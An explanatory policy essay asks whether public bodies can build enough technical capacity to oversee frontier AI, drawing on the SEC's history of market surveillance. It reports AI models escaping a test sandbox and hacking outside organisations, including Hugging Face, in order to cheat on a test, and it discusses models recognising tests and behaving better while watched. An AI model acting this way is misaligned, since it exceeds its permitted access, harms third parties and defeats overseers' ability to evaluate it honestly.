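# Can regulators build enough in-house technical capacity to oversee advanced AI?

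## What AI oversight requires, and why stock-market surveillance is a useful comparison

AI oversight is how public bodies check the companies that develop artificial intelligence, especially the handful that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Britain and the United States set up specialist government bodies for it in 2023, and since August 2026 the European Union has had the power to fine developers that break its rules. The companies hold much of the information these bodies need. How much of it officials can find out for themselves depends on their in-house technical capacity, which is what a public body can do with its own staff, tools, computing power and data, without relying on contractors or the companies it oversees. The capability gap is the difference between what an industry can do technically and what its regulator can understand, test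 or reconstruct.

Such gaps existed before AI. In 1978, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock and options markets, set out to build its own computer system for watching them, and it has been working on the same problem ever since. AI oversight has a record of only about three years, so evidence of what happens to such projects after launch has to come from an older field. Stock-market oversight has the longest documented record.

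### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator applies binding rules. It can demand information, order changes and punish a company that refuses. A government testing institute measures what AI systems can do and advises on the results, and it sees unreleased models only because the companies agree to show them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research organisation inside a government department that tests AI models. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is a centre in the Commerce Department that tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the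 US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*.

UK AISI's early access to models shows that companies find it worthwhile to cooperate with a body that cannot fine them, but they might be less open with one that can. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow in Britain.

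### What an oversight body has to do

Testing is the most familiar oversight task. Staff give a model a set of problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and count how many it solves. They also try to get round its safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse dangerous requests. UK AISI does both, and also studies how well AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Test results are hard to interpret because a model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Telling the difference takes people who know how developers get the best out of a model.

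Checking a developer's safety claims begins after the company has run its tests and drawn a conclusion, such as that the model cannot help anyone build a chemical weapon, or that it could but the safeguards will prevent it. An official then has to judge whether the tests support the conclusion, and preferably rerun some of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on “institutional faith”. A public body that can only read the company's report is close to doing that, because it has to take the company's word for what happened in the tests.

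Oversight also requires investigating incidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). To reconstruct such an incident, an investigator needs the logs of what the models did, the exact model versions, and the set-up of the test environment, all of which the developer holds. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

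The AI Office later sent questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a model that had got into three outside organisations. It sent them because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

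Verifying compliance with rules can be more like ordinary legal work. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from these requests that the Office expects a provider to have worked out whether the rules on the riskiest models apply to it, drafted its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply. A good lawyer could check most of that list. But the Office also asked providers of the riskiest models about their additional duties, and regulators cannot tell from paperwork alone whether a company has properly assessed the danger of losing control of its model, because that is a technical question.

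### The four parts of capacity

All of this work draws on people, on tools and computing power, on data and access, and on legal powers.

The AI Office's safety unit is one example of staffing for AI oversight. When a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

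UK AISI is an example of a public body with both tools and computing power. It publishes its own testing software, Inspect, for other researchers to use, and it has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Computing power matters because a serious test may run a large model through thousands of long tasks, on the same kind of chips that AI companies are competing to buy.

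Data and access means being able to examine the model itself and the records around it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it responds) and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. Such logs could reveal the test questions to the developer, which could then train its next model to pass them.

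The same regulation gives the Commission the legal power to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and it has made an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act.

Keeping the parts separate is useful because a body can have one without another. UK AISI gets access to models before release but has no power to compel it. An office with the legal right to a model's weights would gain little from them if it had no chips to run the model and no staff who knew what to look for.

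### How market surveillance works

Market surveillance is the computer-aided search of trading records for insider trading, manipulation and other violations. The records consist mainly of orders and trades. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares, usually at a stated price, and whoever placed it can normally cancel it until it is filled. A trade happens when a buy order is matched with a sell order.

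Some manipulation exploits the gap between the two. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them. Suppose buyers are offering at most $10.00 for a share and sellers are asking at least $10.02. A spoofer who wants to sell 1,000 shares enters an order to sell them at $10.04, then enters orders to buy 50,000 shares at $9.98 and $9.99. Other traders, many of whom use computer programs, see the apparent demand and expect the price to rise. They buy the cheaper shares on offer and then the spoofer's at $10.04, and the spoofer cancels the buy orders. The spoofer makes only $40 more than by selling immediately at $10.00, so the trick becomes worthwhile when it is repeated many times a day.

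Someone who looked only at the public record would see an ordinary sale. The SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), an account of the agency's own market-data platform, explains that the public tape gives trades and the best prices on each exchange but leaves out orders to buy below the best bid. The 50,000 shares were in orders of that kind. Those orders appear in the exchanges' detailed data feeds, which are used mostly by the most sophisticated trading firms.

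To catch the spoofer, an investigator needs an audit trail, a record of every order and trade, including changes and cancellations, that shows who did what and when. An order may pass through several firms and exchanges before it trades, so their records have to be linked. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that in the current American system each step carries an identifier, and the system links these identifiers in a “daisy chain” to reconstruct the order's full history.

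No analyst could read such a record from end to end, so software searches it and raises alerts, which are automatic flags for a person to review. The SEC's *Market Oversight Surveillance System* (1980) describes a system the agency had begun planning two years earlier. The system was meant to compare unusual movements in price and volume with the news and signal an alert when it found a possible violation. An alert that turns out to involve no wrongdoing is a false positive.

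Industry bodies do much of this surveillance. Under American law, every national stock exchange is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and so is FINRA, the association that polices brokerage firms. An SRO must make its members obey both the law and its own rules. The SEC supervises the SROs and can demand records from both them and the brokers. In 1980 it described a hierarchy in which brokers watched their own staff, the SROs watched the brokers, and the SEC watched the SROs.

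The main American dates are these:

- 1978: The SEC starts work on the Market Oversight and Surveillance System (MOSS), its first attempt at a surveillance system of its own.
- 2010: In the Flash Crash of 6 May, US share prices plunge and largely recover within minutes.
- 2012: The SEC requires the SROs to plan a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of US stock and options orders.
- 2013: The SEC begins to use MIDAS, the Market Information Data Analytics System, which contractors supply.
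- 2016: The SEC approves the SROs' plan for CAT.
- 2026: The SEC opens a review of CAT and the other audit trails.

### Where the comparison holds

AI and securities trading are both technical industries that change faster than public bodies usually do. In 1980 the SEC complained that its staff had to meet growing duties with “nonexistent or outmoded systems” while new marketplaces developed around computers. Options markets produced about 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and about 243.8 billion by March 2025, according to SEC staff. AI regulators have had a similar experience in less time. The Hugging Face break-in came days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect.

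Private employers in both fields also pay more than governments do for people who understand the technology, and trading firms and AI developers compete for many of the same mathematicians and programmers. In 1980, at the start of the SEC's efforts, the New York Stock Exchange alone had several hundred people working on surveillance, while the SEC called its own surveillance and inspection staffs severely limited.

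AI oversight most closely resembles stock-market surveillance in who holds the data. For several decades the SEC and the self-regulatory organisations (SROs) learned about trading by sending brokers questionnaires, known as blue sheets after the colour of the paper. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s, but the regulator still had to know what to ask for and whom to ask. The AI Office's requests for information in 2026 look much like blue sheets, and AI does not yet have anything like a shared audit trail.

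### Where it fails

Trading offences have legal definitions. In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing by name in the futures markets, and a programmer can turn much of the definition into a search: large orders on one side, a small trade on the other, then a quick cancellation. Prosecutors still have to prove intent. Nobody can write such a search for a dangerous AI capability that no one has seen yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Testers can use the list to decide where to look, but it doesn't specify what score on which task would be too high. The contrast is only partial, because the SEC's 1980 plan also had staff scanning trading data for “possible new violation conditions”,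 and some AI Act duties, such as publishing a summary of a model's training data, are about as definite as a trading rule.

Trading also leaves standard records, in which every order has a price, a quantity, a time and a sender. A developer's evidence about a model is a mixture of test logs, training records and internal messages, and each company keeps them in its own way. This could be the least permanent of the differences, since trading records are standard largely because regulators insisted on it. The SEC warned in 1980 that its system would remain limited unless the industry standardised its trading data. The audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options began in 1996 and 2000 because legal settlements required the industry to build them.

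AI regulators have an easier task in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models, whereas the SEC was responsible for about 6,000 brokerage firms in 1980. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for active enforcement, uses this point in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, to argue that an office with limited staff should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

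The hardest difference to get round seems to be that an AI test has to produce the behaviour it measures, whereas a trading record describes something that has already happened and doesn't change when an analyst looks at it. American road-safety officials test cars by running them into walls, an example that ABC News uses, and a car does not crumple differently because an official is watching. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote diesel software that recognised official emissions tests and held pollution down while they lasted. A language model may learn to recognise signs of a test from its training, without anyone intending it, and then behave better than it would in ordinary use. The EU's power to switch off a developer's logging keeps the company from learning what the testers asked, but it doesn't stop a model from responding to signs of a test in the questions themselves.

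## The main answers, and the factual questions that divide them

An official may suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. If no government employee can find out, the most likely person to ask works for the developer. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel describes this problem as information capture, in which regulators who cannot check companies' claims come to depend on the companies they oversee.

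Capture means that private interests steer public policy towards their own ends. It often works through money and jobs, as when an official hopes for a post in industry, or through familiarity, when officials come to regard the people they oversee as colleagues. Information capture requires neither. A company can overwhelm an agency with technical documents or hand over only part of its evidence, and officials who cannot tell what is missing will base their decisions on what they received. This can happen without bad faith, since a developer that believes its model is safe will tend to send the evidence that persuaded it.

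According to von Knebel, thin budgets make this worse because understaffed regulators rely more on companies for information and sometimes for personnel. Borrowing staff from industry can also deepen the dependence, since an agency that hosts them for a year and learns nothing lasting will have to borrow again. But keeping industry at a distance won't solve the problem when most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Capture also doesn't always make a regulator useless. Von Knebel uses a distinction from the scholars Carpenter and Moss between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which leaves regulation well short of what it could achieve.

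In 2026, people who worry that regulators lack the technical capacity to oversee advanced AI mostly propose a combination of four approaches: building the expertise inside government, licensing outsiders who have it, giving public bodies more legal power, and trusting developers to police themselves alongside a small government body.

### Build the expertise inside government

The most direct remedy is to hire people who can do the checking. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led the British taskforce that became UK AISI in 2023, set out to bring leading AI researchers into government. The institute is now a benchmark in American proposals.

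The most detailed of those proposals comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It begins with questions that officials have to answer and no company has a commercial reason to answer for them. How capable can a freely downloadable model become before the help it could give with biological weapons makes it too dangerous? Do foreign models contain hidden backdoors that make them unsafe for power grids or water systems? Competition keeps much of the relevant knowledge secret, and what is public circulates among experts outside government. IFP concludes that the government needs its own team with the mandate, access and skill to answer these questions.

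CAISSI, which most of these proposals still call by its earlier name, CAISI, has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, a third of it from a loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million a year, and that a centre able to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. Of that $84 million, $24.6 million would go to building tests and standards, and $13.7 million to running the tests and following the industry. IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and a total cost of about $350,000 per person. Senior researchers would need salaries above that scale. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's estimate for the minimal version.

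Two of the assumptions behind the $84 million look optimistic. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would free the engineers for other work. Models have outgrown most AI tests much faster than that. IFP also budgets for computing power at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year. That may be enough if developers run their models for the government free of charge, but the centre would then depend on them for one of the four parts of capacity.

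Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, put more of the blame on personnel rules. They write for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. By their figures, ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025 and those of the most senior officials at $250,600, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned over $500,000. A recruit from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. Agencies can already skip much of the formal selection process when they hire for AI posts, but that doesn't help if the pay and the required share sales deter people from applying.

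So Salvador and colleagues want to let each agency head hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal rules on hiring and pay, as the Pentagon already can for other specialists. They also want a part-time reserve that would let people work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. The reserve is mainly a plan for getting AI into the armed forces, and it would work poorly for oversight because developers' employees would be helping the government check developers.

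The same brief argues for foresight partly so that the government can deregulate sooner. It argues that a small office tracking the growth of AI computing would have seen the coming electricity shortage years earlier and removed the rules that held up new supply. In-house expertise therefore has supporters among people who want fewer rules for AI companies as well as those who want more.

The idea's main sponsor in Congress is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029, let the centre charge fees to large developers, and let it pay critical technical experts above the federal scale. The same month,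 the House Science Committee advanced a narrower Obernolte bill that would put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill offers much less money because a House rule capped the sum at $20 million and stopped attempts to raise it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

This approach works only if enough capable people accept perhaps half of what industry would pay them, and if legislators keep funding them after the scare that prompted the money has faded. Critics will say that no government can outbid companies like Meta, which has reportedly offered individual recruits as much as $1.5 billion. Supporters reply that the government doesn't have to. Salvador and colleagues note that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission, and that the US Tech Force, a new federal programme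 with places for 1,000 technologists, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. (An expression of interest is not a commitment to join, though, and the fellows serve for only one or two years.) IFP points out that its $84 million would buy about one F-35 fighter jet, and that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's institute as a share of the national budget.

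### License and supervise outside assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic think better pay would not be enough. They argue that even if the government could recruit top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new tools for checking AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they write, “This is just not what the public sector is good at.” Their proposal for regulatory markets, which they first made in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), would cover Clark's employer, among other companies.

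Hadfield and Clark's argument starts from a lack of technical detail in AI rules, which they call the technical deficit. Canada's toy rules specify how far a flame may travel along a doll's fabric in seven seconds. By contrast, AI laws and guidelines set goals such as fairness, robustness or openness to human oversight, and leave developers to work out what these mean. Governments have hoped that industry standards bodies would supply the detail, but those bodies have mostly written management procedures. One international standard requires a company to adopt a responsible-AI policy, assess the effects of its systems and keep records, but lets the company decide what counts as good enough.

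More detailed industry standards would run into a problem called the democratic deficit. Engineers who work mostly for the companies concerned have no mandate to decide for everyone else what counts as discrimination by a hiring program, or how much risk is worth taking for faster innovation. Engineers could safely settle the rules for steamboat boilers among themselves because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about discrimination and acceptable risk.

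In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, either companies or nonprofits, whose methods it expects to achieve that outcome. Every company in the field must then buy the services of one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, inspects the company's systems and data, and can impose fines. Companies can switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but in theory not to a more lenient one, because a regulator that misses the government's targets loses its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to draw investors and engineers into building tools for overseeing AI, much as profits now draw them into building AI. They also argue that several countries could license the same private regulator and hold it to different targets, without first having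 to agree on common rules.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model must hire a licensed testing firm. Experts at the licensing agency would then judge whether a firm's methods justify high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to help produce any toxin on a list of dangerous ones. The experts would at first have to decide for themselves what "high confidence" means, but would add firmer criteria and numbers over time.

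An obvious weakness of the plan is that the assessors want the business of the companies they assess. Hadfield and Clark raise this themselves, with two examples. Credit-rating agencies approved investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and American aviation officials relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX, two of which crashed. They reply that the government neglected its part in both cases, because it had no formal oversight of the rating agencies and badly underfunded its aviation inspectors. They argue that a government prepared to withdraw licences would have an easier job than it has now, because it could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, and competing regulators would have a reason to report one another for cheating.

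That arithmetic works for AI in banking or hiring but not for frontier models, because so few companies build them. The government would be overseeing a handful of assessors instead of a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a field of two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market in regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, also raises doubts about whether developers' staff would leave to found assessment firms and whether those firms would survive without an AI company buying them.

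Outcomes are an even harder problem. An official can count self-driving car accidents but not the biological attacks that a good test prevented, so the official has to judge the assessor's methods instead, which takes much the same knowledge as judging the model. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme requires more in-house expertise in government and that the difficulty of recruiting it “will not be eliminated”. Their proposal therefore depends on whether supervising assessors takes much less expertise than supervising developers, and for catastrophic risks that seems doubtful.

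American legislators have taken up the idea anyway. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISSI would license "independent verification organizations", and any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. According to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office, verifiers would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited. This is an odd choice, since Hadfield and Clark list protection from liability among the reasons the rating agencies failed.

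Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July 2026 with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, mentions no such immunity and lists a ban on material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. They could see a developer's unredacted records at any time, and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry. However, the verifiers would have to use a great deal of judgement, because the standard accepts a developer's safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

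The bill would require a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argues in a statement from Obernolte's office that this spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill but points out that a company that had not yet sold anything would be exempt even if it had spent far more than $10 billion, because the requirement covers only companies that meet both thresholds.

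The bill's defenders mostly stress flexibility. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, likes that the bill does not write one testing method into law and that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. King expects verifiers to compete on reputation, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might equally avoid one known for being strict. The threat of losing the licence therefore has to be what keeps verifiers strict, so somebody in government must be able to recognise shoddy work. King seems to see this, and asks Congress to invest heavily in CAISSI as well.

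Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, would use outside assessors but not rely on a market to supply them. A presidential order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part are asked to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving selected partners access. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for those models and decides which ones meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, organisations such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that work under long-term government contracts. Those contracts restrict outside work, so the centres would not need developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

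Liu acknowledges that adding another body takes time and money. The reply is that these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Liu's plan handles the conflict of interest in Hadfield and Clark's scheme better than a licence does. But the centres must have or be able to hire people who understand frontier models as well as developers do, and experience with earlier AI and cybersecurity projects does not guarantee that. Private evaluators such as METR, which already works inside some developers, may be closer to the technology.

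### Put legal powers and access first

If experts in a public agency or a licensed firm find something alarming, somebody still has to act on it. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, argues that CAISSI already has some of the best technical talent in Washington but had little influence on the government's main decisions about AI in 2026, because neither the AI companies nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to listen to it.

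More money would not change that. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the narrower Obernolte bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, “maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more”. King quotes Bullock calling the FRONTIER Act “by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced”. Bullock considered the earlier draft “net-negative as written”.

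The case for legal powers has three parts, and each could be right without the others. One is authority, because advice competes with lobbying and an adviser without formal powers can lose to anyone the president listens to. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power would increase the government's need for expertise, because the Secretary would need people who can explain the evidence and defend it against the developer's scientists.

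Another question is whether regulators will have enough access to companies. A company with something to hide has the most reason to withdraw from a voluntary agreement, so access could fail when regulators most need it. The right to see unredacted records is meant to prevent this.

The remaining part is independence from politicians. An office that exists only because a minister created it can lose its leader, its budget or its permission to publish when the minister changes his mind. An act of Congress would make that harder. The advocates of legal powers agree on this with the America First Policy Institute, which also wants the centre established in law to protect it from future administrations. They also question whether it belongs in the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISSI to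 the Department of Energy, War or State for that reason. Those departments aren't neutral about AI either, since each has its own uses for it.

Legal powers improve oversight only if officials are willing to use them against companies that their own government regards as national assets, and only if companies hand over better information under compulsion than they would have given freely. UK AISI is an awkward case because it has no regulatory powers and yet, as Transformer acknowledges, seems to have more influence in government than its American counterpart. Transformer replies that the British approach may not transfer because the two governments work differently. That may be true, but the British case suggests that an institute's standing with ministers can partly substitute for legal powers.

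Another question is whether Congress will act at all. Bullock thinks AI legislation may come in bursts, with nothing happening for a while until an accident or a frightening new ability creates sudden demand for a stronger agency. If so, the advocates of legal powers should worry about hiring as much as the think tanks do, because an office given large new powers during a crisis will not have time to train anyone to use them.

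### Let developers police themselves

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies represented (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to set up “robust internal controls”, to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should track what models can do and keep the models from hacking into other systems.

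Trump told reporters that AI companies “have to self-police” because the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them. The people who want to spend $84 million on CAISSI would agree with much of this claim about the capability gap, but they think the government should close the gap, while Trump treats it as a reason to leave the work to the companies. The argument also rests on the harm that bad regulation could do. “We can't stifle it,” Trump said of the technology, as Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had already described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier set of congressional AI principles obsolete, which supports the view that legislation cannot keep up.

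In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite made a more careful case for self-policing, in a form he called “enforced self-regulation”, in an article that Hadfield and Clark cite. A company's own inspectors know the business better than government inspectors do, and there can be more of them. Under Braithwaite's proposal, each company would write rules to fit its own operations, and a public agency would approve them. The company's inspectors would have to report any violation that managers refused to correct, and the state could punish the company for breaking its own rules. Much later work on regulation similarly proposes using companies' expertise and their interest in keeping costs down to reach goals that governments set. Google was more confident, writing in 2019 that self-regulation and joint regulation with government had been “largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use”.

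The White House accord keeps Braithwaite's inspectors but omits most of the enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to Rugaber and colleagues, a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The government would also keep a testing centre, with the $27 million that the administration has requested for CAISSI. Both bodies could notice broken promises but could not force companies to keep them.

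The accord will work if a company fears a disaster, or the lawsuits after one, enough to hold back a profitable model while its rivals release theirs. Auditors also have to be willing to give clients bad news, and company boards have to act on it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

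The signatories respond that safety and progress go together. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that companies are developing technology to make AI safer alongside technology to make it more capable. Trump added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who misused AI. That offers some reassurance about fraud, but prosecutors act only after the harm is done, and most of the concern about frontier models is about harms that nobody could undo.

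A better reply is that the accord is only a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it that way, and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed, said that how to address the risks was “still under discussion”. Several signatories may therefore see self-policing as a stopgap. If it is one, the government will need enough expertise to know when to replace it.

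### Six factual questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress. The rest depends on facts, and the long record of stock-market surveillance is relevant to most of them.

1. Can governments leave the technical work to industry bodies or outside assessors? Licensing and self-policing both need assessors who stay honest about the companies that pay them. Stock exchanges have policed their own members for decades.

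2. Can public bodies hire and keep the experts? IFP's plan fails if they cannot. So, less obviously, does a licensing scheme, which needs officials who can tell a rigorous assessor from a careless one.

3. Do regulators stay in control when vendors build their tools? A public body with good staff may still buy its software from a contractor, and Liu would have contractors do the assessments. Officials could then escape their dependence on developers and end up dependent on suppliers.

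4. Can staff cope with false alarms, and what do they miss? All four proposals assume that somebody can pick out the serious warning from the rest, whether that person works for an agency, a licensed verifier or the developer.

5. Does expertise matter without legal powers and guaranteed access? If bodies without powers often change what companies do, the case for new laws is weaker than Bullock thinks. If companies and ministers ignore good advice, a bigger budget for CAISSI will buy little safety.

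6. Has the gap with industry narrowed or widened? Hadfield and Clark believe that public bodies cannot keep pace with a fast-moving industry by themselves, and the SEC has been trying to do so since 1978. If the SEC has gained ground, even slowly, that counts against them. If it has fallen further behind despite its money, staff and legal powers, the case for building expertise inside government looks much worse. Self-policing would not look better as a result, because a government that understands less and less about an industry also becomes less able to tell whether the industry is policing itself.

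## Can the technical work be left to industry bodies or outside assessors?

Until 1934, American stock exchanges ran themselves much like private clubs. Government studies early in the century had concluded that the exchanges put their members' interests above those of the investing public. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC to supervise the exchanges but left most of the policing to them. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said the government would keep its shotgun “behind the door, loaded, well-oiled, cleaned, ready for use”, and hope never to use it. The remark appears in *Securities Regulation* (1986), a study of the arrangement by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

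A licensed AI assessor would be in much the same position as an exchange under Douglas's SEC. The SEC's experience is useful because the agency set out in 1978 to do more of the technical work itself and changed its mind three years later.

### The system the SEC planned

By the late 1970s SEC officials thought that supervising the exchanges was no longer enough, partly because of options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so its value depends on the share's price. The biggest share market was in New York, but the biggest options market had opened in Chicago in 1973.

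Suppose a trader owns options to buy 200,000 shares at $50. The options expire this afternoon and will be worthless if the shares stay at their current price of $49.90. If the trader buys enough shares in the last few minutes to push the price up to $50.50, the options will be worth $100,000, which may be far more than the trader loses on the shares. Officials in New York would see a burst of buying before the close, and officials in Chicago would see a large position in options. Someone would have to see both to recognise the manipulation, and the SEC argued in 1980 that no single exchange had the information or the responsibility to do so.

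The SEC was not much better equipped. It handled each type of record separately, and its staff did most of the cross-checking by hand. Collecting everything about one person, firm or share could take a long time, and staff had no good way to spot irregularities across several markets. The agency was referring to these problems when it complained of “nonexistent or outmoded systems”.

MOSS had five planned functions. The SEC expected to spend about 77% of the development money on two of them, an audit trail and a trade watch to raise alerts. A third, regulatory analysis, would let staff simulate the effects of a new rule and search past trading for new kinds of violation. The other two were more administrative. One would track where investigations had stalled, and the other would schedule inspections and share their results with the SROs.

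The SEC planned to build all this in five years for about $15 million, including running costs, with a staff of 57, only 19 of them in new posts. In the first year it would use price and quote data available without any changes by the industry. Standard customer identification, and records of orders still waiting to trade, would be added only in the last two years, and the SEC expected that stage to have a “major impact” on the industry. So even with its own system, the SEC would have depended on exchanges and brokers for the most valuable data.

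The SEC began a pilot of MOSS, its trading surveillance system, in New York in early 1980. By February 1981 the pilot covered 670 stocks and 20 option classes (a class is all the options on one share), and 13 algorithms searched the records for unusual trading. These figures come from *Cat on a Hot Tin Roof* (Selway, 2026), a speech by the director of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets. For comparison, about 12,000 American companies had registered with the SEC. The agency spent $1.76 million on MOSS in the 1981 financial year. It kept some of the data for only 60 days, and couriers carried the clearing records, which show who owes what after a trade, to Washington every day. The agency also had trouble finding vendors who knew how to build the system.

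### Why the SEC handed the work over

In July 1981 SEC staff finished moving the pilot's programs to a computer at the agency's Washington headquarters. In August the SEC's new chairman, John Shad, invited the heads of the three largest exchanges in the pilot to discuss an industry-run alternative, according to the agency's annual report for that year. Shad had arrived in May from the brokerage firm E.F. Hutton, where he had been vice chairman.

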